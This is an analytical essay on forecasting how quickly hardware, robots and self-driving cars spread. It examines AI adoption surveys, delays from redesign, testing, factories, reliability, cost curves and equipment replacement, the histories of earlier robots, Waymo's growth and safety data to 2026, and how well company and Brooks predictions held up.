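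Surveys of people give higher figures than surveys of firms. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work and 50% of adults used it outside work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). At about the same time, 18% of firms used AI. Much of the difference comes from counting every firm equally, since most firms are tiny and large ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that the share rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Some of the remaining gap may come from workers who use chatbots that their employers don't treat as part of the business.

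Even a firm that answers yes may have changed very little. In the same study, 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales, so only about 8% of all firms used it in four or more. A function can also count after a single use of AI, even if the same staff still do the same jobs in the same order.

The share of businesses using AI is nevertheless growing quickly. If it went from 18% to 25% in about 11 months and continues along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will pass 50% in 2029, less than seven years after ChatGPT's release. The calculation is rough because the ceiling may be lower and the two figures may not count businesses in exactly the same way. But it suggests that AI will reach half of businesses far sooner than Brooks's rule implies, at least by the Census Bureau's undemanding definition of use.

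These surveys do not measure how long firms will take to reorganise their work around AI. Pfleeger describes an earlier case in which buying new technology did not always change how people worked. In the years before 1998, many organisations bought programs meant to automate parts of software development and trained their staff in new methods. A count of purchases would have shown rapid adoption, but some of the programs soon disappeared from the market, and developers never properly used some of the methods.

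A forecast for a physical product should distinguish the same two milestones. The number of firms that have bought a machine for a trial may rise quickly while the number that rely on such machines every day stays low. Forecasters who want to know how much work the machines will do should predict the second number.

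## Why hardware takes longer, and how to check whether a new product will

Past lead times are a good guide to a new product only if it faces the same delays as earlier products. Six delays are common in hardware, and few products face them all. Slow redesigns, expensive experiments, factory building and the need for reliability mainly hold up the first sale and early production. High early prices and the long life of old equipment slow a product's spread after launch.

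### Slow redesigns

A programmer can change a line of code and run the program again within minutes. An engineer who changes a physical part may have to order new components, remake the moulds and repeat the durability tests. One change can also force others. Changing the length of a robot arm, for example, can affect the motors, batteries, manufacturing process and choice of suppliers (Coding VC, *Deep Tech Companies Are Built Different*).

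Chip design allows a fair comparison, because engineers can often build the same function either as a factory-made chip with fixed circuits or as a design loaded onto a programmable chip, which they can change later. Thomke (1998), in *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products*, compared similar projects of both kinds and found that the fixed chips took 2.2 times as much work. Teams with programmable chips built many prototypes and learned from each one, and Thomke attributes over 43% of the gap to differences in how the teams experimented. If a programmable design took 10 person-months, the fixed one would take 22, and at least five of the extra 12 would come from the way the team experimented. Thomke measured work, not calendar time, so the result doesn't show how many months slow redesigns add.

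Custom chips rarely work the first time. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects said that their first manufactured version succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. Many of these 320 respondents worked on processors and AI chips, so simpler chips may do better. Each new version needs a new set of masks, the stencils that pattern the chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, an advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars, and each redesign delays volume production by months. A company whose product depends on a new custom chip should plan for at least one redesign.

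The delay also depends on the company. According to McKinsey's *Racing to EV production*, Chinese electric-car makers develop a new model in about 24 months, while mass-market manufacturers take up to 45. The Chinese companies save some of this time by making test parts in cheap polymer moulds before ordering metal ones. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates that better tooling practice saves one to four months. Chinese manufacturers may also be faster because they test less. A consultant quoted by TechSpot says they are willing to skip full validation if necessary. TechSpot also quotes Nissan's chief financial officer as saying that going from a digital model to physical production takes about 12 months and that nobody can shorten this. AI tools may shorten the earlier stages, and the consultancy AlixPartners (2025) thinks companies could cut up to eight months from a five-year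 cycle.

The forecaster should estimate how many redesigns a new product will need and how long each one will take. Six redesigns at three months each take a year and a half, while six at one week each take six weeks. The bed-technology company Eight Sleep needs 12 to 18 months for each new version of its product. Its co-founder Alexandra Zatarain says in Stanford eCorner's *Challenges and Joys of Hardware* (2024) that most of this time goes into building a prototype, testing it and building the next.

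### Expensive experiments

Investors usually pay for a start-up in stages, so they can stop if early results are bad. If the first useful test needs a working machine, they have to spend a lot before they learn anything. They will fund fewer such companies, and each will get fewer attempts.

*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) examines what happened when software experiments suddenly became cheaper. Until 2006, an internet start-up had to buy servers without knowing whether it would have any customers. That year Amazon began renting out computing power in small amounts. The paper compares funding before and after the change in industries that could use the new service, such as software and online retail, with funding in industries that gained little from it, such as machinery, chips and medical devices.

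First funding rounds in the software group shrank by about 20% relative to the other group (estimates ranged from 15% to 27%). But among start-ups that survived at least three years, the total raised did not change. Cloud computing had reduced the cost of finding out whether a company would work, but not of building a large one. The file-storage company Dropbox, for example, rented Amazon's machines while it was small and moved to its own once it had grown.

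Investors responded by funding more companies and abandoning more of them. The number of companies in the software group that received a first round rose from about 375 a year to over 700. In the other group it rose from about 350 to 450, so that group's share of newly funded companies fell from 48% to 39%. Funding for hardware did not fall in absolute terms, but software companies gained many more chances to find a product that sold. Ewens and colleagues measured funding, not development time, so their study supports the mechanism but doesn't show how long the delay is.

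A forecaster should therefore ask how much it would cost to find out whether the product works and whether anyone wants it. Simulation can reduce that cost for hardware too. INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998), which summarises Thomke's study, recommends starting with simulation, while a design still has many errors, and switching to real prototypes once simulation finds few new ones. Simulation helps less if the main uncertainty is how customers will treat the machine.

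### Factories and suppliers

To serve a million new users, a hardware company may need a new building, specialised equipment and suppliers willing to expand with it, whereas a software company can rent more servers.

Chip factories are an extreme case, but they have good records. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas. American factories also became slower to build, taking 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s. Chinese factories took an average of 675 days in the 2010s.

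These figures leave out planning and permits. Semiconductor Digest reports an industry estimate that a plant needs 38 months in the United States, and 34 in Europe, to go from permits and design to first production. A very large plant in Taiwan took about 20 months. The choice of country can therefore change a product's launch date by a year and a half.

Once a factory opens, its workers have to learn to make the product well, which can happen quickly. In a study described by Chicago Booth, the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson followed a car plant as it began building new models. Defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks. A second shift, which started in the seventh week, never had the high defect rate that the first shift started with. But the plant belonged to a major carmaker, and the economists left out the first few weeks, when it built prototypes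 and trained its staff. A start-up opening its first factory should expect a slower start.

Many hardware companies avoid most of this delay. Nvidia became profitable in five years partly because other firms made its chips. A forecaster needs to know whether existing factories can make the product, and whether it needs any part that nobody yet makes in large enough quantities. One scarce part can delay a product even if all its other parts are standard.

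### Failures that do damage

Users usually restart an app that crashes, but a machine that fails may drop its load, stop a production line or injure someone. In *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)*, Stefik (2024) gives the example of a robot feeding a strawberry to a disabled person. The berry may squash or roll off the plate, the person may cough, and the fork may hit a tooth.

A robot that attempts one task a minute makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds in 96% of them, it fails about 19 times a shift. At 99.9%, it fails about once every two shifts.

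Whether 19 failures are too many depends on how long each one takes to fix. If a worker can fix each in one minute, one person can look after about 25 robots. If each takes 20 minutes, a single robot needs more than six hours of help per shift and saves hardly any labour. At a 99.9% success rate, 20-minute failures would take up only about 10 minutes a shift. A robot with a 96% success rate may therefore sell well for sorting parcels but be useless for handling glass.

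Dangerous failures also take a long time to rule out. If a machine makes n attempts without failing, its maker can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, provided the attempts are independent and typical of real use. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the maker needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or just over six shifts. Showing that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a million attempts takes about three million attempts without one, or 6,250 shifts. At one shift a day, that would take 100 robots about two months and a single robot about 17 years. After a major design change, the maker may have to start counting again.

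Production experience reduces defects, but each further reduction takes more output. *Learning by Doing* (Picker, 2012) reports from the same car-plant study that each tenfold increase in cumulative output halved the average defect rate. Cutting defects by a factor of ten takes 3.3 halvings, so at that rate cumulative output would have to grow about 2,100-fold. Assembly defects differ from a robot's mistakes, and engineers can improve robots without building more of them. But a maker that has quickly gone from 90% to 99% reliability can't assume it will reach 99.9% just as quickly.

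Regulators may also have to approve the product. Coding VC observes that most hardware companies need permits, safety certification or other approvals, while most software companies do not. The delay varies so much between products that a forecaster should estimate it from the regulator's records for similar products. The forecaster should also establish the worst damage a single failure could do.

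### Brooks's ten-year rule

*Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* offers a forecasting rule based on experience with reliability. Under the third law, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each further decade adds another nine, giving 99.99% after 20 years and 99.999% after 30.

Brooks bases the ten-year gap on personal experience, having "rarely seen" customers use a robot that relies on a technology first demonstrated less than ten years earlier. Brooks co-founded iRobot, and few people have more experience to draw on. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025) lists when various abilities became dependable. Planning a route across a flat map became dependable 20 years ago, and building maps from camera images only in the last three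 years. But Brooks does not say when a laboratory first demonstrated each ability, so the list can't confirm the ten-year gap.

Brooks's number has also changed. In a 2019 interview with Luckbox, he said that it takes 30 years to get from a laboratory demonstration to a practical product, and gave the self-driving car as an example. The 10-year and 30-year figures agree if driving needs 99.999% reliability and most other tasks need only 99.9%, but Brooks applied the 30 years to practical products in general. The rule is too imprecise to give a date by itself, because its main number can be 10 or 30 years.

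The 2020 pandemic offers a partial test, because hospitals suddenly wanted robots and had a strong reason to accept imperfect ones. In *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response*, Barfoot, Burgner-Kahrs and colleagues (2020) found that robots already in wide use spread fastest, followed by existing models that makers could easily adapt. They judged that new robots for tasks such as taking swabs were unlikely to be ready in time. This supports Brooks's warning about demonstrations, but it shows only that urgent demand can't turn a demonstration into a product within months. That would be equally true if the usual delay were three years, so it doesn't establish how long the delay usually is.

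The claim about additional nines of reliability has the least support. If robots improved with output as slowly as the car plant did, cumulative output would have to double every 11 months for ten years to add another nine. Some products may grow that fast, but that would be exceptional, and Brooks's account gives no reason to think reliability improves on a fixed schedule.

For a robot that has to work unattended among people, ten years from the first demonstration of the actual task is still a sensible first guess. A task that a laboratory first showed in 2020 would therefore be ready in about 2030. Sales may begin earlier where failures are cheap to fix. A researcher could test the rule properly by listing the tasks that robots performed at conferences 20 years ago and recording when, if ever, each became a dependable product.

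### Wright's law

The first units of a new machine are expensive, and many buyers wait for the price to fall. But the price falls largely because the maker produces more, so this waiting can keep output low and prices high for years.

The engineer Theodore Wright noticed in 1936 that the cost of aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the modern terms for this relationship, which one can write as

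C = C₀ × (Z / Z₀)^(−α)

Z is the number of units ever produced, and C is the cost of making one more. C₀ and Z₀ are today's values, and α sets how steeply the cost falls. The learning rate, the fraction by which the cost falls each time Z doubles, is 1 − 2^(−α). For Wright's aircraft it was about 20%, which makes α about 0.32.

Suppose a machine costs $100,000 to make after the first 1,000 units, and the learning rate is 20%. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8:

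| Units ever produced | Cost of the next unit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 2,000 | $80,000 |
| 4,000 | $64,000 |
| 8,000 | $51,200 |
| 16,000 | $40,960 |

If most buyers will pay no more than about $41,000, the maker has to find buyers who will pay more for the first 16,000 units, or sell them at a loss. Reaching 16,000 units takes four years if cumulative output doubles every year, and eight if it doubles every two years. These figures are very sensitive to the learning rate. At a 10% rate, the cost falls to $41,000 only after about 355,000 units.

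Batteries are the best-known modern case. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020) estimates a learning rate of about 20% for lithium-ion cells. Colin McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, reports that the average price of a battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. If a 20% learning rate explained the whole fall, cumulative output would have had to grow more than 3,000-fold. Other factors also lowered the price, and BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest drop partly to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and a switch to a cheaper type of battery.

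It is hard to tell how much of a fall in cost comes from production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that output usually grows at a fairly steady rate, so a cost that falls with output looks almost the same as one that falls with time. The Second World War helped to separate the two, because governments ordered weapons for military reasons rather than because they had become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) that production experience and general technical progress mattered about equally. A company that speeds up production may therefore get only about half the savings that the formula predicts.

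The formula also applies only once a product is on the market. Before that, costs may rise, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out, so a prototype's cost is a poor starting point for a forecast. A forecaster can check whether this cause matters for a new product by comparing its present cost with what most buyers would pay and working out how many doublings it would take to close the gap.

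### Waiting for old equipment to wear out

Even a better and cheaper product may spread slowly if buyers already own something that works. Suppose machines last 15 years, their ages are evenly spread and the total number stays the same. Then one-fifteenth, or 6.7%, wear out each year. Even if every replacement is of the new kind, the new machines will take 7.5 years to make up half of those in use and 15 years to make up all of them.

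Few products win every sale at once. If the new kind rises steadily from zero to 100% of sales over ten years, it makes up a third of the installed base after ten years and half after 12.5 years.

Catalytic converters come close to the simple case, because nearly every new American car had one within a year. The formula gives 12 years to reach 80% of all cars if cars last 15 years, and 10 years, the figure Grubler and colleagues report, if they last 12.5. Growth in the total number of cars would also have shortened the wait. The formula is therefore accurate enough for a first estimate, as long as the forecaster has a realistic figure for how long the old equipment lasts.

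The delay disappears if the product doesn't replace any equipment. Most people who bought their first mobile phone didn't have to wait for an old one to break. Buyers may also scrap a working machine if the savings are large enough. If a new machine costs $15,000 a year to own but saves $20,000 a year in running costs, the buyer loses $5,000 for each year of waiting. So a forecaster needs to know what the product replaces, how many years that equipment has left, and whether the savings justify replacing it early.

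### A checklist for new products

The table has a question for each of the six causes. A product whose answers mostly point to speed is closer to software than to the slow hardware in the historical record, even if it is a physical object.

| Question | Fast answer | Slow answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long does a redesign take? | Days or weeks | Many months |
| What does the first useful test require? | A simulation or cheap sample | An expensive working machine |
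| Who can make it? | Existing factories, from standard parts | A factory or supplier that doesn't exist yet |
| What happens when it fails? | The user tries again | Someone may get hurt, or a regulator must approve it |
| Can most buyers afford it now? | Yes | Only after many doublings of output |
| What does it replace? | Nothing, or something cheap | Costly equipment with years of life left |

One long delay can outweigh five fast answers, and some delays overlap, so counting the slow answers isn't enough. If approval takes three years and a factory takes two, a company that builds the factory while it waits for approval is delayed three years, but one that can't finance the factory until it has approval is delayed five.

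A plastic stand that holds a phone on a desk may reach stores within months, because the answers to all six questions point to a quick launch. A new mould may take some weeks, but the maker can print a sample in a day, test demand with a small batch and hire an existing factory. The stand also costs little and can't do much harm. A phone case with a built-in battery takes longer, because batteries can catch fire and need safety tests.

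For a new surgical robot, most of the answers suggest that it will take a long time. Its maker needs a working machine before it can learn much, has to prove that the machine is safe, and may have to repeat some of the tests after a redesign. Hospitals that already own a surgical robot may keep it for years. Manufacturing may be easier, since a maker that sells only a few hundred machines a year may not need a large factory. Surgeons still control today's surgical robots, as Stefik notes, so the maker of a robot that operated by itself would also have to show that it can work without them. For such a device, a forecaster should use the record of earlier medical machines, including those that never won approval.

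A software update to machines that customers already own avoids most of the delays. Transport Topics' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark* describes how the German head of the Chinese carmaker Leapmotor was on the Autobahn when the driver-assistance system braked sharply and jolted the car sideways. He emailed the engineers in Hangzhou before a meeting, and they had sent the car an update by the time he came out.

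The update still counts as slow on the question about failures, because it controls a heavy object moving at high speed. A change that takes an hour or two leaves little time for testing, and a bad update can reach every car as fast as a good one. An update that changes a machine's menus can go out at once, but one that changes how the machine moves needs nearly as much testing as new hardware. Updates also can't add a missing sensor or a stronger motor. If 10,000 suitable machines are in use, an update can reach all of them within days, but further spread depends on how fast the maker can build and sell more.

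## How long earlier robots and self-driving cars took

Earlier robots are the closest precedents for new ones because their makers needed similar motors and sensors and had to persuade similarly cautious buyers. Their timelines vary widely. iRobot sold 100,000 Roomba vacuum cleaners within two years of the first sale, but factories took about 24 years to install that many robot arms. Self-driving cars took 33 years to go from a freeway demonstration to a paid driverless service open to the public.

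### Seven robots from prototype to scale

The table covers four kinds of robot that lasted and three whose makers closed. The 1,000th unit counts as a sign of volume production, and the 100,000th as a sign of wide use. The figures in brackets are years since the first sale. Most of the dates come from company histories and press reports, and some are accurate only to within a year or so.

| Robot | Working prototype | First sale | 1,000 units | 100,000 units | Outcome |
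|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arms, from Unimate onwards | 1959 | 1961 | 1973 or earlier (12 at most) | About 1985 (24) | 5 million in use in 2025 |
| Da Vinci surgical robot | 1997 | 1999 | 2008 (9) | Not yet (27 so far) | About 11,000 in use |
| Roomba vacuum cleaner | 1999 | 2002 | 2002 (0) | 2004 or earlier (2 at most) | 55 million iRobot cleaners sold |
| Kiva warehouse robot | 2004 | 2006 | About 2008 (2) | 2017 (11) | 1 million Amazon robots by 2025 |
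| Baxter factory robot | Not published | 2012 | 2018 or earlier (6 at most) | Never | Maker closed in 2018 |
| Cozmo toy robot | Not published | 2016 | 2016 (0) | 2018 or earlier (2 at most) | Maker closed in 2019 |
| Jibo home companion | 2014 | 2017 | 2017 (0) | Never | Maker closed in 2018 |

For the five robots with a known prototype date, the first sale came two or three years after the prototype. The median time from first sale to the 1,000th unit was two years, with a range of less than one year to about 12 years.

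Far fewer robots reach 100,000 units. Four of the seven did, in a median of about six and a half years. The median for all seven is 24 years, because da Vinci has not reached 100,000 after 27 years, and Baxter and Jibo never will. Adding one more failure would leave no median, because only half the robots would have reached 100,000. One example is SoftBank's talking robot Pepper, which the company stopped making in 2020 after about 27,000 units.

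The gap between prototype and sale looks short partly because these prototypes were early versions of planned products, built on older ideas. The inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a programmable arm in 1954, seven years before Unimate went into use. The engineer Joe Jones built a small floor-cleaning robot at MIT in 1989, 13 years before the Roomba went on sale. Da Vinci grew out of research that SRI, a Californian institute, began in the late 1980s. A forecaster starting from a university demonstration should therefore allow roughly ten years until the first sale, as Brooks's rule suggests, although three successful products aren't enough to confirm the rule.

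### Slow robots and quick robots

Unimate was a hydraulic arm that General Motors used in a New Jersey plant to lift hot metal castings, a dangerous job for people. Its maker, Unimation, did not make a profit until 1975. Factories worldwide had about 3,000 robots in 1973 and 66,000 in 1983, an increase of 36% a year. The fast growth began around 1974, when electric arms with microprocessor controls came on the market.

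In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts 5 million robots in use in 2025, up 9% on the year before. The number has grown by an average of about 11% a year since 1983. The IFR expects annual installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, or by about 8% a year. Growth was therefore fastest in the second decade after the first sale and has been slower for the more than 40 years since. A forecaster who extended the 1973 to 1983 growth rate for another 20 years would have predicted about 31 million robots in 2003, when the actual number was about 800,000.

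Da Vinci, a robot that a surgeon steers from a console, has grown slowly for a different reason. Each system costs a hospital well over a million dollars, and few hospitals need more than a handful. Surgeons use the 11,000 systems in service for about three million operations a year, so the robot is common in some kinds of surgery even though it is far from 100,000 units. For an expensive machine with few possible buyers, the share of operations or hospitals is a fairer milestone than the number of units.

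The Roomba and Cozmo spread quickly for reasons that a forecaster could have found with the checklist of delays. Both cost a few hundred dollars or less at launch, outside manufacturers could build them, and neither could do much damage. A Roomba that misses a patch of carpet can clean it the next day. Roomba buyers also didn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out, because most kept their ordinary vacuum cleaner.

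Kiva's robots were heavier and worked for businesses, but they too had an easy environment. They drove under shelves, lifted them and carried them to workers, following coded stickers on the floor in an area people stayed out of. Amazon bought the company in 2012 for $775 million, which gave Kiva a customer that could use hundreds of thousands of robots. Amazon then stopped supplying them to other companies, so its fleet is a good measure of how fast one very large firm can automate, but not of how fast many separate buyers will.

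The robots that took the least time each did one narrow job in a place where mistakes had minor consequences or no people were present, so they are weak precedents for a robot that must do many jobs among people.

### Robot makers that failed

Rodney Brooks founded Rethink Robotics in 2008 to make robots that could work safely beside people. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says the company delivered thousands of robots to factories between 2012 and 2018, in two models called Baxter and Sawyer. One Sawyer in Oregon ran for 35,236 hours before its owner retired it in late 2025. So the robots could do useful work, but Rethink didn't sell enough of them to survive. Weak demand cannot be the whole reason, because the Danish company Universal Robots, which sold more precise arms for similar work, had sold about 25,000 by 2018.

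Jibo was a talking home robot that turned its head to face people. Its maker took orders in 2014, promised delivery in late 2015 and shipped the robot two years late, at $899. By then Amazon was selling a $50 speaker that could also answer questions and play music. The length of the delay understates the harm, because a cheaper product took part of the market while Jibo was still in development.

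Anki, which made Cozmo, reached volume production as fast as any company in the table, but it ran out of money in 2019 after raising about $200 million and selling more than 1.5 million robots of all kinds. Its closure shows that a robot can sell quickly as a toy or novelty without bringing in enough money to develop the next one.

The market for household robots kept growing even as iRobot headed for bankruptcy. According to the IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the companies in its survey sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, up 37%. That is more than half the number of cleaning robots iRobot had ever sold.

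### From a German freeway to paid driverless rides

In 1987, the engineer Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich had a van drive itself along an empty stretch of freeway at up to 96 kilometres an hour. It used cameras to follow the lane markings. In 1995, their next car drove most of the way from Munich to Denmark by itself, with a person ready to take over.

Progress then depended on better sensors and on someone willing to pay. DARPA, a Pentagon agency, offered prizes for races between driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first race, held in the desert in 2004. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, six of the 11 finalists completed a course of about 60 miles among other moving cars on a closed air base. Brooks recalls that people began to see self-driving cars as practical after this race. Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009.

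The project became the company Waymo, which began charging for rides near Phoenix in 2018, usually with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the public rides with no one in the driver's seat in part of the Phoenix area. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) also dates Waymo's robotaxi service to 2020.

That service came 33 years after Dickmanns's van, 13 years after the Urban Challenge and 11 years after Google's project began. The 11-year figure is the closest match for the table's "prototype to first sale", since Google meant to build a usable car from the start. It is about four times as long as for any robot in the table. Dickmanns's van followed lane markings on an empty road, but a taxi must also cope with cyclists, roadworks and drivers who break the rules. And because any mistake might kill someone, Waymo could not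 start with a poor product and improve it while customers used it, as iRobot could.

### Waymo in late 2026

Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo provides over half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. At this rate, Waymo would take about 38 years to provide a billion rides. Uber reached a billion within about five years of its first ride. Unlike Uber, Waymo has to equip and maintain every car.

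Waymo's fleet is growing quickly from a small base. Brooks cites an estimate of about 1,840 cars in August 2025. By October 2026 there were roughly 4,000, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). These are spread over more than a dozen cities, so Waymo must run far fewer cars in San Francisco than the 4,000 or so that the licence there allows. People familiar with the company's plans expect 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

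The fleet will reach 100,000 in 2031 if it keeps doubling about once a year, or in 2034 if it grows by 50% a year. That would be 11 to 14 years after the first driverless public service, slightly longer than Kiva's robots took and much less time than factory arms took.

The lower growth rate is based on the number of rides in California, where Waymo does most of its business. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% more than in April. In the third quarter, 47.9% of the miles driven had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo may be adding cars faster than riders, or preparing to serve new areas. Either way, fleet size currently overstates the growth in use, so rides are the better milestone.

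The cars also still need help from people. California's data for the quarter show that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, and at that rate a fleet driving five times as far would need about five times as much help. Brooks describes a shortage of this help during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and often sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

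Freeways have been another obstacle. Waymo first offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, stopped them nationwide in May 2026 after problems at construction sites, and began to restore them in late July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area south of San Francisco. Six days later California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo again paused freeway trips everywhere. It says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The pause left Waymo's passengers unable to take driverless freeway trips, 39 years after Dickmanns's van drove itself on a freeway. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of Waymo's 13 operating areas as having had freeway service.

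### How safe the cars are

Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, but an independent study also found large reductions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Crashes with injuries were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

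The IIHS result has limits. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that it covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but it did slightly worse than them in Austin, where it had driven few miles. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the average will hold in the next city.

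Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. American drivers have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about three would be normal in 270 million miles, and chance could easily produce one or six. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo changes its cars and software so often that it is hard to draw firm conclusions. He also expects the public to demand that the cars be much safer than human drivers as the service expands. If so, robots that already outperform people may still have to wait for permission before they can be widely used.

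### What companies promised

Car and technology companies had expected all this to happen much sooner. The table gives some of their best-known promises.

| Company | Year of promise | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 2016 | Large numbers of driverless taxis in service by 2021 | Closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Lyft | 2016 | Most of its rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Human drivers still provided nearly all rides |
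| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its company Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
| Waymo | 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by 2022, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars of all kinds in 2026, giving some 70,000 rides a day |
| Tesla | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Started in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each |

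A table of famous promises could exaggerate how wrong companies were, because people remember the worst ones. In 2017, before the outcomes were known, Brooks compiled a better sample of 20 predictions by senior executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none came true on time or has come true since. If the 18 were independent, the true share of such promises that companies keep would very probably be below 17%. But they all relied on the same immature technology, so their failures are closer to one large mistake than to 18 separate ones. Brooks also defines a driverless car strictly, so he may have counted as failures some predictions that came true late under a looser definition.

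Waymo's more recent promises have been much more reliable. It promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did, for a total of five cities. It then promised five more for 2026. By September it had opened in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, although it was letting riders in gradually in the newest three. These promises covered only the year ahead and involved repeating what Waymo had already done elsewhere, whereas its earlier ones depended on solving problems that no company had solved. Forecasters can give a company's schedule some weight once the company has a working service to copy, but very little before then.

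### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, when such promises were common, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions and said he would review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that an event would not happen before a given year. The table compares some of the predictions with what had happened by late 2026.

| Event | Not before | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
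| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major city | 2021 | Waymo opened in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 | Debatable |
| Driverless delivery vehicles in a small part of a major city | 2023 | The start-up Nuro began delivering pizza in Houston in 2021 | Probably too pessimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed 10 cities in 2026 | Right |
| Electric cars at 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right |
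| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | 14 cities by September 2026 | Probably right |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | 2028 | None in use by mid-2026, by Brooks's account | Probably right |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 | Eight years too pessimistic |

Brooks's predictions were far better than the executives', but his biggest mistake was about the event that mattered most to the industry. In the scorecard he concedes that Waymo has a service that "looks and feels like" the one he predicted, eight years ahead of his date. He does not count this as a plain miss because remote staff help the cars. He puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but differ from what companies promised.

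Brooks is being generous to himself here. His 2018 prediction described a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points, and the comment beside it said that Uber and ordinary taxis already offered that choice. The prediction did not mention remote help. Brooks can fairly reply that "driverless" then meant a car that needed no human at all. But he wrote in January 2026 that people were believed to step in every few miles, and California's later figure is one assisted stop every 200 miles. The two measures may differ, since staff can perhaps advise a car without its stopping, but the help looks much rarer than he assumed.

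Brooks was also inconsistent. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, he agreed to count services with remote help towards the 50-city prediction. To his credit, this made the prediction easier to disprove. But if he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, that prediction would be wrong.

The 50-city prediction will probably hold, but it is less certain than Brooks suggests. He reasoned that Waymo would be in ten cities at the end of 2026 and would need five times as many within a year. Starting from 14 cities, it would need about three and a half times as many. The 100 largest American cities also include suburbs such as Mesa and Chandler, both near Phoenix, so counting by city boundary would give Waymo a higher total.

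Brooks admits that he was too optimistic in other cases. He thought electric cars might reach 30% of US sales as early as 2027, but their share is still far below that. He also expected more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space by 2026. He marks his prediction that conversational programs with long-term memory would be in use by 2025 as too optimistic as well. That may be too harsh, because by then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations.

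Brooks scored well partly because of how he worded his predictions. "Not before 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a cautious forecaster can be right nearly every time without estimating when anything will happen. A list of earliest dates also doesn't help readers anticipate fast hardware growth. Brooks admits that SpaceX's Falcon 9 surprised him, because its total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. He had made no prediction about it, so this doesn't count against him.

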